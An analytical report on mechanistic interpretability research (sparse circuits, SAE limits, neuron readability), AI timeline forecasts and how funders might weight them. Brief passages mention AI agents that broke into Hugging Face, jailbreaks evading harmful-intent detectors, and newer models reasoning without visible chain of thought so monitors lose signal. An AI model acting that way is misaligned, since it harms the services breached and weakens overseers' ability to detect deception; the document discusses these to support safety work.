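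Computing power is a bigger obstacle. OpenAI's researchers estimated that a weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much as an ordinary model of the same ability. Gao accepts that the method cannot reach frontier models by itself. Researchers hope that small, fully explained models will reveal patterns that recur in larger ones, which they could use to design methods that need less computing power. The sparse models are therefore an early step in a long programme, and a funder with a near deadline should value them less than one with more time.

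### How researchers test a circuit

A circuit can be small because it leaves out part of the mechanism. To test for this, researchers disable everything outside the circuit and see whether the model still shows the behaviour. How strict the test is depends on how they disable the rest.

The 2022 team used mean ablation, which replaces each activation outside the circuit with its average, taken over sentences much like the ones under study. Those sentences all contain names and lead up to another name, so the average still carries that information and the circuit doesn't have to supply it. Gao's team averaged over the whole range of text used in training. This removes most of the information the examples share, so the circuit has to supply more of it.

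Causal scrubbing also tests what researchers believe about the components inside the circuit. For example, to test the claim that a channel records only whether a quotation mark is single or double, they replace its activation with one from a different text that has the same kind of mark. If the claim is right, the model should perform as before. Performance will drop if the channel also carries other information the model needs, because the swap will scramble it. A full test makes such swaps throughout the circuit at once.

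| Test | Activations outside the circuit | Activations inside the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Mean ablation over the task | Average over similar examples | Computed as usual |
| Mean ablation over training text | Average over all kinds of text | Computed as usual |
| Causal scrubbing | Taken from random texts | Taken from texts that the explanation treats as equivalent |

Gao acknowledges that the newer circuits have passed only the middle test in this table, which is weaker than full causal scrubbing. Every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise, so those tests can't yet distinguish a method that explains half of a network's behaviour from one that explains nothing.

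Stricter tests create an incentive problem, which Gao thinks the field must solve by valuing rigour more. A researcher may spend a year making an explanation pass a stricter test and end up with a circuit that looks no more impressive than the last one. A funder who judged ambitious projects by how striking their findings are would therefore reward the wrong work.

### Tracing circuits in large models and explaining tiny ones

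Anthropic's circuit tracing gives up some rigour to work on frontier models. Researchers replace the model's MLP layers with a trained substitute made of sparse features, run the resulting model on one prompt and graph which features influenced which others. When Claude 3.5 Haiku had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph led from features for Dallas through features for Texas to the answer, Austin.

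Such a graph describes the substitute, which only approximates the model. It also takes each head's attention pattern as given, so it doesn't explain how the model computes that pattern. When Anthropic presented the method in March 2025, it said the method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts its researchers had tried. Understanding a graph took a person several hours, even for a prompt of a few dozen words.

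Parameter decomposition starts from the weights instead of the activations. Researchers look for a set of simple pieces that add up to the original weights:

W ≈ W₁ + W₂ + W₃ + …

Parameter decomposition splits a model's weights into pieces, which are trained so that the model needs only a few of them for any one input and gives nearly the same output when the others are switched off. Each piece should then correspond to something the model has learned to do. A good decomposition describes how the weights produce the activations, which a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not attempt. Gao calls the approach promising. It was first applied to toy models, and a later version has decomposed a small language model.

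ARC's AlgZoo challenge, published in January 2026, shows how hard complete explanation is even for very small models. The AlgZoo models have fewer than 1,500 parameters (weights and similar adjustable numbers), and ARC trained them on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. The largest model that ARC's researchers thought they more or less fully understood had 32 parameters. They put substantial effort into a model with 432 parameters but failed to fully understand it. GPT-1, which Gao proposed as an early milestone, has about 117 million parameters.

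ARC sets an unusually high standard for an explanation, which must let researchers calculate how accurate the model is without simply running it on many examples. Researchers with a looser standard would say they understand larger networks. But estimating rare failures requires something close to ARC's standard, so current results are furthest from providing the benefit that depends most on a complete explanation.

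### What SAEs leave out

The approximation error of SAEs was larger than the usual scores suggested. Bushnaq (2024) measured it in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* by replacing a language model's activations with an SAE's approximation of them. The model then usually predicted text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. This loss came from one SAE at one layer, and studying a circuit requires several SAEs.

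The usual score hides this because it compares the SAE with deleting the activations. Suppose a model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors, is 2.0 normally, 2.2 with the SAE, and 10.0 with the activations deleted. The SAE has then "recovered" (10.0 − 2.2) / (10.0 − 2.0), or 97.5%, of the loss. But lowering a model's loss from 2.2 to 2.0 takes far more computing power than an equal improvement early in training. Gao agreed that computing power is the better measure, while Nanda replied that converting loss into computing power is difficult because researchers seldom know exactly how loss would fall with more training.

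In March 2025, Google DeepMind's team published a practical test of detecting harmful intent in users' requests. Some requests used jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's safeguards, and these were unlike the examples used to train the detectors. The baseline, an ordinary linear probe, performed almost perfectly on both familiar and unfamiliar requests.

Detectors that used a single SAE feature could not fit the training examples. Detectors that used about 20 features did well on familiar requests but clearly worse than the probe on unfamiliar ones. Training SAEs on chat data to suit the task closed only about half the gap. A probe trained on the SAE's approximation of the activations also did worse on unfamiliar requests than one trained on the activations themselves, so the SAE was losing information useful for the task.

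In the test, SAEs did badly at detecting a known concept, a job well suited to probes. The test was weaker evidence about using SAEs to look for unknown concepts, and the team did find them helpful for spotting faults in its datasets. The lost information is the more serious finding for the ambitious agenda. If an approximation leaves out something as ordinary as part of a model's evidence of harmful intent, researchers can't assume that what it leaves out is noise.

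### Why larger models are harder

Self-repair makes it hard to test a network's components one at a time. In the indirect-object circuit, backup heads copy the right name when researchers disable the heads that normally do it, so disabling an important component may change little. The circuit also contains negative heads that make the correct name less likely, and researchers who left them out would misjudge how much the other heads contribute.

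An explanation may also hold only for certain inputs. A mathematician commenting on Gao's post asked whether researchers might cover all the relevant data with small regions, each with its own valid explanation, and still have no explanation for the whole. Such local explanations would be enough for a developer who knows which inputs a model will receive, but they would help much less in the unfamiliar situations where the ambitious agenda is supposed to be most useful.

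The behaviour that worries safety researchers most also tends to unfold over a long time. Google DeepMind's team wrote in December 2025, in a passage Henry quotes, that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", which involve large models, complex environments, agents and long chains of thought. The agents that broke into Hugging Face fit this description closely. If a person needs hours to trace a circuit for a few dozen words, tracing one through an agent's whole transcript isn't feasible without extensive automation.

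### Goodfire's case that neurons are readable

The difficulties with SAEs arise because researchers replace the network with an approximation, which they do because single neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread the evidence for this mixing. Cammarata had helped produce some of that evidence, including a famous neuron in the image-recognition model InceptionV1 that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a later summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, Cammarata's new explanation is that the neuron detects a V shape common to both.

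Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with newer architectural improvements designed to help deep networks learn, keeping the model size and training data the same. Researchers had been able to interpret almost no neurons in the original's last layer, but Cammarata found 99–100% of those in the new version easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes gave similar results. A small model might have one neuron for cars in general, while a larger one had separate neurons for many kinds of car. If superposition were the main reason neurons are hard to interpret, the small models should have packed unrelated things into the same neuron.

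The essay attributes most of the remaining mixtures to neurons coming to detect more things during training. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might think it combined unrelated things.

Cammarata reports a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model with 32 billion parameters. The audit treats each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". It estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Goodfire found similar results in models with trillions of parameters. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure.

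The 90% figure depends heavily on definitions, as Cammarata acknowledges. Researchers have to decide how weak an activation can be before it no longer counts, and when to count two related functions as one. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines. One researcher might treat all three topics as a single theme, while another might count them separately. Cammarata advises treating the figure as a rough indication.

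Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), relies less on such judgements. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few specialised groups of neurons called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts raised the model's loss by 2.9%. The researchers also had AI agents experiment on neurons and write a short description of each. A second model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a given passage, and was right 95% of the time when the comparison passages were random text.

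In a harder test, similar to the one Gao proposes for features, the researchers removed a neuron's activations and substituted ones that a model had simulated from the neuron's description. Where the neuron fires strongly, the substitution repaired 73% of the repairable damage. AI agents could also use the descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than any text in a collection of ten billion tokens, which would be difficult if the descriptions were wrong.

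These results are impressive for descriptions written by AI agents, but they fall short of a complete account. Distinguishing a neuron's texts from random ones is fairly easy, and small errors could add up if researchers replaced every neuron at once. The 2.9% rise in loss is also larger than it looks. Early studies of language models found that loss is roughly proportional to computing power raised to the power −0.05. By that rule, training a model with about 56% of the computing power would raise its loss by the same amount, since 1.029⁻²⁰ ≈ 0.56. The weak activations evidently do something useful, and they are the ones that Tigges and colleagues describe least precisely.

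### Replies to Goodfire

Independent researchers have tested parts of the argument. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in a Llama model contributes the word "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. A description based only on the texts that activate it did not mention John. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that changing a fact usually requires changing many neurons, but those neurons tend to represent concepts related to the fact.

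Shone and Dunlap read the neurons' outputs with the Jacobian lens, so a tool that has proved useful in audits is also useful for the ambitious agenda. Their results support Cammarata on neurons but leave open whether superposition occurs elsewhere. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that it probably does. Linsefors thinks a language model compresses many features into its residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to, because space there is scarce. In the neurons, Linsefors argues, overlapping features would interfere too much. As further evidence against superposition in the neurons, Linsefors cites a parameter decomposition in which the MLP layers had fewer active pieces than neurons.

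Full reverse-engineering also gets harder as models grow. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated Goodfire's test of weak activations on 23 open models, keeping just enough neurons to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even with a perfect description of every neuron, explaining a 1,000-token answer from the largest model would mean accounting for about 286 million activations and how they combine.

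In the same post, inneratom-ai questions how typical Goodfire's figure is. Tigges and colleagues did not count one group of neurons that is always switched on. Including it raises the share of active neurons the model keeps under Goodfire's rule from the published 7.8% to about 18%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the apparent clarity came from how the model sorts tokens before they reach the experts. inneratom-ai has not yet run that check on the model Goodfire used, or tested Cammarata's 90%.

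Established researchers were mostly cautious. The MIT Technology Review summary reports that Potts considered the essay little more than a hunch, and that Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture. Both were responding to the essay, before the companion paper appeared. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) adds that Nanda thought the essay stretched the word "readable" too far. Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models.

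Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because they measure different things. Knowing what most of the words in a book mean is useful, but it is far from following the plot. Cammarata accepts that nobody yet knows how much combinations of neurons matter. The findings also come from open models. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the methods work on those companies' unpublished architectures, but expects at least some of them to transfer.

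If Goodfire is right, full reverse-engineering would take less work, because researchers could study a network directly without first training an approximation of it. They could also avoid losing the part of the network's activity that SAEs fail to capture, which made SAEs unsuitable for a complete account. This would considerably improve the prospects for full reverse-engineering, but it would still be far from complete, since most of the remaining work is to explain how the neurons produce behaviour together.

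### Hendrycks's objection to the aim

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks better tools will not make full reverse-engineering succeed. In a May 2025 essay, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued that large networks are complex systems, like the weather or the brain, whose behaviour people can't usefully reduce to a few simple mechanisms. A model may take up a terabyte, so an explanation short enough for a person to grasp would have to leave out nearly all of it, including details that matter.

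They also pointed to a decade of disappointments. Google DeepMind researchers had spent months studying how the company's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model chooses the letter of the right answer in a multiple-choice test, but their explanation only partly held when they changed the letters. The negative SAE results had appeared two months before the essay. Hendrycks and Hiscott wanted researchers to work from the top down, starting with patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to concepts such as honesty. Probes and steering vectors work this way, so the objection doesn't apply to most of the pragmatic agenda.

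Potts answers the general form of this objection by comparing neural networks with living things. A neural network is a closed, deterministic system that people built, and they can measure or change any part of it. It should therefore be easier to understand than a cell, and biologists have not given up on understanding cells. The comparison is a reason to keep trying, but it also partly supports Hendrycks, because biologists have learned a great deal without ever fully explaining an organism.

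The 2026 neuron results count somewhat against Hendrycks's argument. They suggest that the small parts of a large network often have functions people can describe, which would not be true of a thoroughly tangled system. They don't show that an explanation of the whole network could be short. Hendrycks's argument is therefore strongest against the hope that one person could hold a full account in mind, and weaker against an account as large as the network that people or machines can consult one question at a time. ARC's estimator would not require anyone to hold a full account in mind.

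Potts considers what someone personally liable for a model's safety would do. In the near term, Potts would rely mainly on large teams of people and AI systems trying to make the model misbehave. But Potts would also invest seriously in interpretability for the long term, because behavioural tests will eventually fail as the stakes rise and models face more determined attempts to misuse them.

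## Turning timeline forecasts into weights

Whether to invest in interpretability for the long term, as Potts would, depends on how likely researchers are to have that long. A timeline is a probability distribution over when a stated level of AI capability arrives. To use one in a budget, a funder has to work out what it implies about the deadline for research, then account for the same research doing more good under some arrival dates than others.

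### What current forecasts measure

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, gives some of the earliest dates. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) forecasts that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) will probably arrive during 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. An SAR has arrived, roughly, when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which beats top human experts at virtually all tasks, arrives before 2028.

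Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, also reports that experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027. They may consider a later date more likely.

A larger panel expects a much longer wait. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May 2026 survey of AI experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events). The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the median expert's date was 2050 and the median superforecaster's was 2047.

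The assumption matters when anyone compares these dates with others. The experts put a 25% chance on AGI by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, but only for the 80% of cases in which it comes this century. Multiplying by 0.8 gives overall chances of about 20%, 40% and 60%, so the date with even odds falls some years after 2050. (This is approximate, because the median answers to two questions need not come from the same people.)

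The panel also set a demanding standard. Its AGI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful tasks. It must also be on sale and cost no more than five times as much to run as human labour. The panel forecast when most of its members would agree that such a system exists. A company could have an SAR internally for years before all this was true. But TED-AI is also demanding, so the definitions explain only part of the gap. The two groups also disagree about how fast AI is improving.

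### How far to trust the forecasts

The AI Futures Project changed its mind mainly because METR estimated in November that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that perhaps 80% of the speed-up came from AI itself. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Three months earlier, the most aggressive of their model-based forecasts had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November.

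They then estimated when an SAR would arrive in several ways. Simple extrapolations of recent trends gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028, while their full model, restricted to runs that matched METR's estimate, gave a median of February 2027. Several of the methods depend on data from one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. METR also would not have been surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical pace. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warn that the modelling may contain errors, though they doubt that any would overturn the main conclusion.

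The group's earlier forecasts moved in both directions. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described superhuman AI arriving in 2027, their single most likely year, though their medians were somewhat later. By December, improvements to their model had made the median for full automation of coding three to five years later. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) attributes more of the change in the group's views to these improvements than to new evidence about AI. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the same kind of milestone moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had hardly changed. The large revision followed in November.

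That history is a reason to distrust any precise date, but the panel's later dates have a weakness too. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, experts also underestimated it, but less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In the panel's own survey, for example, experts and superforecasters expected the best model to complete software tasks of three to four hours with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, while the survey was still open.

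Underestimating benchmark progress for eighteen months justifies moving some probability towards earlier dates, but it doesn't show that a forecast for 2050 is wrong, since progress could stall later. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) falls between the two groups but much closer to the AI Futures Project, giving somewhat less than even odds of an SAR in 2027. Without a slowdown, Mowshowitz would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to an SAR existed by the end of 2028.

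A funder who partly trusts both groups should combine their probabilities rather than their dates. Averaging 2027 and 2050 gives 2038 or 2039, which neither group considers especially likely, and a research plan built for then would not suit either date well. If one forecaster gives a 50% chance of AGI before 2028, another gives 2%, and the funder trusts them equally, the combined chance is 26%, with much of the remaining probability spread over later decades.

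### From a milestone to a deadline

None of these forecasts gives the deadline directly. Mowshowitz distinguishes the arrival of a capability from other events, including when AI has taken over AI research and the point of no return, when human decisions can no longer change the outcome. The point of no return is closest to the deadline a research funder needs. It could come well after an SAR if developers proceed carefully, or soon after if they let AI systems build their successors with little checking.

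The deadline for a research result is earlier still, because developers need time to adopt it:

research deadline = point of no return − time needed to adopt the result

A steering experiment needs almost no adoption time if the researchers already work inside the company. A new training method could need a year of engineering before it improves any frontier model. So if two projects finish on the same day, one may be adopted before the deadline and the other after it.

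Forecasts that assume no slowdown also need a correction. If a forecaster gives a 50% chance of some milestone by a certain date without a slowdown, and there is a 20% chance of a slowdown long enough to rule it out, the overall chance is 0.8 × 50%, or 40%. Most of the slowdowns now under discussion are too short to matter here. *Anthropic slows its next AI as calls to pace AI converge* (Linford, 2026) reports that Anthropic postponed training its next frontier model by six weeks and asked Congress to consider an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before significantly more capable models help to improve future ones. A few months could give researchers time to complete an audit that is nearly finished, but would hardly change the prospects of a programme that needs several years. An international agreement to slow development for years would improve those prospects.

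### How long each agenda needs

Pragmatic teams aim for results within months or a few years, whereas one commenter on Gao's post gave the ambitious agenda ten years. If an SAR arrives in 2027 and the point of no return comes soon after, even an 18-month project could finish too late. If the panel's dates are right, a ten-year programme would probably finish in time.

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei set Anthropic the goal that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei wanted the equivalent of a brain scan for AI, a check-up that would probably find tendencies to deceive or seek power, among many other flaws. The same essay gives a more cautious forecast, in which Amodei would "bet strongly" on interpretability reaching this point within 5 to 10 years, between 2030 and 2035. The 2027 date was therefore a target, at least three years earlier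 than the dates Amodei would bet on.

The target was early because Amodei thought AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" might exist by 2026 or 2027. He also suggested that democracies could use export controls on chips to gain a one- or two-year lead, and use part of it to get interpretability ready. That would push back the deadline without speeding up the research.

2027 is weeks away, and the evidence suggests that the field is not close to the goal. Researchers have used steering, NLAs and the Jacobian lens to find real problems in models, but this doesn't show that the methods can reliably find most problems. Nobody knows what share of a frontier model's problems they catch, because measuring that would require a full list of the problems. Anthropic's team has also moved away from its former main aim, which Lindsey describes as fully understanding how networks work.

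One reason for the shift is that developers may need monitors of a model's internals before AGI arrives. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If that trend continues, developers will need these monitors as soon as the written reasoning stops being informative, regardless of when AGI arrives.

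In September 2026, Amodei published an essay calling on developers to slow frontier AI development, partly because AI systems across the industry are now helping to build their successors. In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Ball (2026) interprets the essay as a request for more time. If that reading is fair, the essay fits the 2030–2035 bet better than the 2027 goal.

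### Leverage and the case for short timelines

A funder can weight each timeline by its probability multiplied by its leverage, which is how much a unit of work changes the outcome if that timeline turns out to be the true one. A timeline with a 20% probability can deserve more attention than one with 40% if work is three times as effective there. If leverage were the same on every timeline, the funder could use the probabilities alone.

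Many people in AI safety think work aimed at short timelines has higher leverage. If AGI arrives soon, few people will have worked on its risks, so each person's work matters more. Researchers can also predict more about AI that arrives soon, because it will probably resemble today's models. And it is easier to recover from expecting AGI too early than from expecting it too late, because in the second case there is no time left to change plans.

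Owen Cotton-Barratt developed the first and third of these arguments in a 2015 paper, *Allocating Risk Mitigation Across Time*. Cotton-Barratt argued that, other things being equal, people should favour early work and risks that may come early, because extra work has diminishing returns and more people will join later. The field might therefore be investing too little in preparing for early AI, even if it was unlikely.

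A simple model shows how large the effect could be. If the benefit of research grows with the logarithm of the total researcher-years completed, N, then one more researcher-year adds about 1/N. If the field completes 1,000 researcher-years before an early deadline and 4,000 before a late one, an extra year of work adds four times as much benefit on the early timeline. These numbers are illustrative, but in any model with diminishing returns, an extra year adds more on the timeline where less research gets done.

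Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) challenges the conclusion. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, compares fully automated AI research arriving by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. It accepts that short timelines are more neglected and carry a higher risk of AI takeover. But longer timelines give people more time to build up money, skills and knowledge. The effective altruism community, which funds much AI safety work, has grown by 10–25% a year. Growth at those rates multiplies resources by about two to six over eight years.

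In the logarithmic model, that growth can cancel the advantage of neglectedness. A donor whose money grows as fast as the field can buy the same proportional increase in research later as now, but a researcher can't save this year's labour for 2035. This helps explain why Forethought thinks experienced people who can start work at once probably have the most leverage on short timelines, while funders should focus on scenarios closer to 2035.

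Forethought's other argument is that preventing a takeover is worth more if the future that follows is better. Its measure of this kind of leverage is

leverage = reduction in takeover risk × value of the future without a takeover

Two of its researchers estimated the second term by multiplying the chances of avoiding extreme concentration of power, avoiding other catastrophes, putting good enough values in charge, and avoiding later failures of reflection or cooperation. One got 0.21 for 2027 and 0.27 for 2035, a ratio of 1.29. The other got 0.044 and 0.068, a ratio of 1.54. On these figures, reducing the risk by one percentage point on the 2035 timeline would do as much good as reducing it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points on the 2027 timeline.

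The estimates are fragile. The researchers call several of their inputs guesses that they can't fully explain, and they say repeating the exercise on another day could have put short timelines ahead. The second term also depends on judgements about world politics that have little to do with interpretability. The stronger point is that leverage varies with who is acting and what they have to offer, so no single bonus for short timelines is correct for everyone.

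The level of risk can also justify more weight on either short or long timelines, because research has the most leverage where the outcome is still in doubt. If a late arrival of AGI would be fairly safe anyway, most of the risk that research could remove is on short timelines. But if an early arrival would almost certainly end in disaster, research would seldom prevent it and would have a better chance of helping on longer timelines.

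### Work that cannot wait

The argument about switching plans assumes that people can postpone work suited to long timelines. In his 2014 essay *The Timing of Labour Aimed at Reducing Existential Risk*, the philosopher Toby Ord explained why this is true of only some work. (An existential risk threatens humanity's survival or its long-term potential.) Ord pointed out that people see distant threats less clearly, so work on a specific risk tends to be better directed when the risk is close. But setting a field's direction, improving its skills and recruiting people are more useful when done early, as is work with serial depth, in which each step depends on the one before.

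Much of pragmatic interpretability fits the first description. A steering vector made for a 2026 model may be useless for a 2031 model, and a team that waits will know better which problems to work on. More of full reverse-engineering has to be done in sequence. Gao's plan, for example, starts with GPT-1 and then moves on to GPT-2, and ten times as many people could not do all the steps at once.

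Delay therefore hurts the ambitious agenda even if the deadline is far away. A four-year programme that starts now finishes in year four. If its funder spends the first two years on pragmatic work instead, the programme finishes in year six and misses any deadline in between. Forethought similarly argues that people can't always put off long-timeline strategies in general without losing something.

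In 2014, Ord recommended that the field spend the next decade mostly on direction, skills and growth, and leave more of the research on specific risks until later. That decade is over, and someone who expects an SAR in 2027 should now take his reasoning to favor targeted work. Much of the effort could still go into foundations for someone who accepts the panel's dates.

### Calculating the weights

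The weight on each timeline combines its probability with its leverage:

wᵢ = pᵢLᵢ / (p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + … + pₙLₙ)

Here pᵢ is the probability of timeline i and Lᵢ is its leverage. Dividing by the sum makes the weights add up to 1. Only the ratios between leverages matter, so a funder can set one leverage to 1 and estimate the others relative to it.

Leverage should describe how much useful work would matter on a given timeline, whichever agenda it came from. It should not include the chance that a particular programme finishes in time, because the next step accounts for that. A funder who assigned short timelines less leverage because reverse-engineering would be too slow for them would count that slowness twice.

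In this example with invented inputs, a funder is deciding whether to start a reverse-engineering programme that needs four years. The funder thinks there is a 40% chance that the deadline falls within two years, a 20% chance of two to four years and a 40% chance of later. The table gives the weights under three assumptions about leverage.

| Deadline | Probability | Weight with equal leverage | Weight if late worlds count half | Weight if late worlds count double |
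|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 2 years | 40% | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| In 2 to 4 years | 20% | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| Later | 40% | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.57 |

The programme finishes in time only if the deadline falls after year four, so its weighted chance of finishing in time, q, is the weight in the bottom row. With equal leverage, q is 0.40. If late worlds count half as much as early ones, their product falls to 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.20 and the sum of the products falls to 0.80, so q is 0.20 / 0.80, or 0.25. If late worlds count twice as much, q is 0.80 / 1.40, or 0.57.

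The effect of leverage is easier to see with odds. The odds of a late deadline are 40 to 60, or 2 to 3. Halving the leverage of late worlds changes this to 1 to 3, and doubling it gives 4 to 3. A factor-of-two error in leverage therefore distorts the weights as much as a factor-of-two error in the odds.

Forethought's estimates would put this funder between the second and third cases. If research reduced takeover risk equally on early and late timelines, and late worlds counted 1.29 or 1.54 times as much as early ones, q would be 0.46 or 0.51. An experienced researcher might share the funder's forecast of when AGI will arrive but be able to reduce the risk twice as much on early timelines. That researcher would halve those ratios, get a q of 0.30 or 0.34, and have good reason to value the programme differently from the funder.

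Changing the forecast can affect q even more than changing the leverage estimate. Someone who gives a 10% chance that the deadline is more than four years away would get a q of 0.10 with equal leverage, or 0.18 if late worlds count double. The panel's experts gave AGI about a 20% chance of arriving by 2039, so anyone who accepts their view and treats AGI as the deadline would give at least an 80% chance that it is more than four years away. Their q would be at least 0.80 with equal leverage, or at least 0.67 if late worlds count half. A funder with limited time would therefore do better to examine the forecasts and the choice of deadline before refining the leverage estimate.

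The four-year estimate is also uncertain, and AI systems that help with the research could shorten it. Researchers could have all the time they need and still fail to explain the network, so q is not the chance that the programme succeeds. A funder can stop a programme early, so a low q doesn't rule out starting one, but it does limit how much of the programme's final value the funder should count on.

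## What changes if AI systems can finish the research

The four-year estimate in the example assumes that people do most of the work. But AI systems capable enough to bring about an early deadline could probably do a lot of interpretability research first, so a short timeline may come with cheap research labour. That could justify either starting a programme that people will never finish themselves or leaving the work until AI can do it.

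### Unfinished research as instructions

A 2025 post, *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research*, argues for starting long research projects even if powerful AI will arrive decades before people could complete them. AI systems will probably begin helping with alignment research before then, or doing it alone. People can direct these systems better towards research that people already partly understand, and can prompt them with even a very incomplete agenda. Without one, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to pursue. Progress made in the remaining years or months is therefore valuable, even to someone who thinks a long timeline very unlikely.

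The post applies this mainly to agent foundations, the theoretical study of goals and decision-making, and contrasts that field with interpretability, which is more likely to be useful soon. Most of the benefits of full reverse-engineering are far off, so the argument fits it better than the rest of interpretability. The commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* who suggested a ten-year standard also thinks that researchers may be able to automate much of the work, and that work done now could prepare for that automation.

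One reader of the 2025 post guessed that short timelines still make long-horizon research about ten times less useful, and warned that a flawed agenda could entrench bad ideas. Another objected that an agenda has no effect unless AI researchers pursue it, so its supporters need to win over the leaders of AI companies. Others replied that outsiders can prompt public models themselves. Outsiders may lose that option, since the companies control most of the computing power and could stop selling access to their best models.

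An experiment on another alignment problem suggests how much human direction helps AI agents do research. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looking for better ways to train a strong model under a weaker model's supervision. Two human researchers had spent a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the weak model's performance and the best the strong model could achieve. After five more days, at a cost of about $18,000, the agents had closed 97% of the gap. They did much better when each started from a different suggestion, even one as vague as using some interpretability tools. Without these suggestions, they quickly settled on similar ideas. Giving them a detailed workflow badly hurt their progress.

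In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents develop training methods to correct ten known faults, such as deception, in small models. They also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours for each. On average, the agents overtook the best human ideas after six hours, and starting from a human idea did not improve the agents' results.

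This is some evidence against the hand-over argument, but the test was narrow. The human researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. All the agents read earlier human research before starting, so the experiment can't show how they would have done without it. Together, the two studies suggest that agents benefit from having varied directions to explore but may need only a few sentences about each. If so, an agenda might be almost as useful for directing AI after one year of work as after four.

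### The case for waiting

If AI will soon do a task at a fraction of the cost, people who do it now are wasting time they could spend on something else. Chen and colleagues paid about $4 an hour in model fees for each agent and $150 an hour for each human researcher. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that alignment has far more exciting research directions than people to work on them, which makes one more unfinished agenda less valuable. *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* predicts that later AI systems will make almost all of today's preparation for automated research obsolete, but still recommends preparing, to gain a head start of months or years.

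A simple model shows how much time a head start saves. Suppose a programme needs H years of human work, and after T years AI labour makes the work s times as fast.

finishing time if people start now = T + (H − T)/s

finishing time if they wait for AI = T + H/s

If AI labour arrives after T years and multiplies the pace of research by s, starting now instead of waiting for it saves T/s years, so a head start saves less time the faster AI makes the work. In the running example, the research takes four years without AI (H = 4). If AI labour arrives after one year and triples the pace, a team that starts now finishes in 1 + 3/3 = 2 years, and one that waits finishes in 1 + 4/3 years, or two years and four months.

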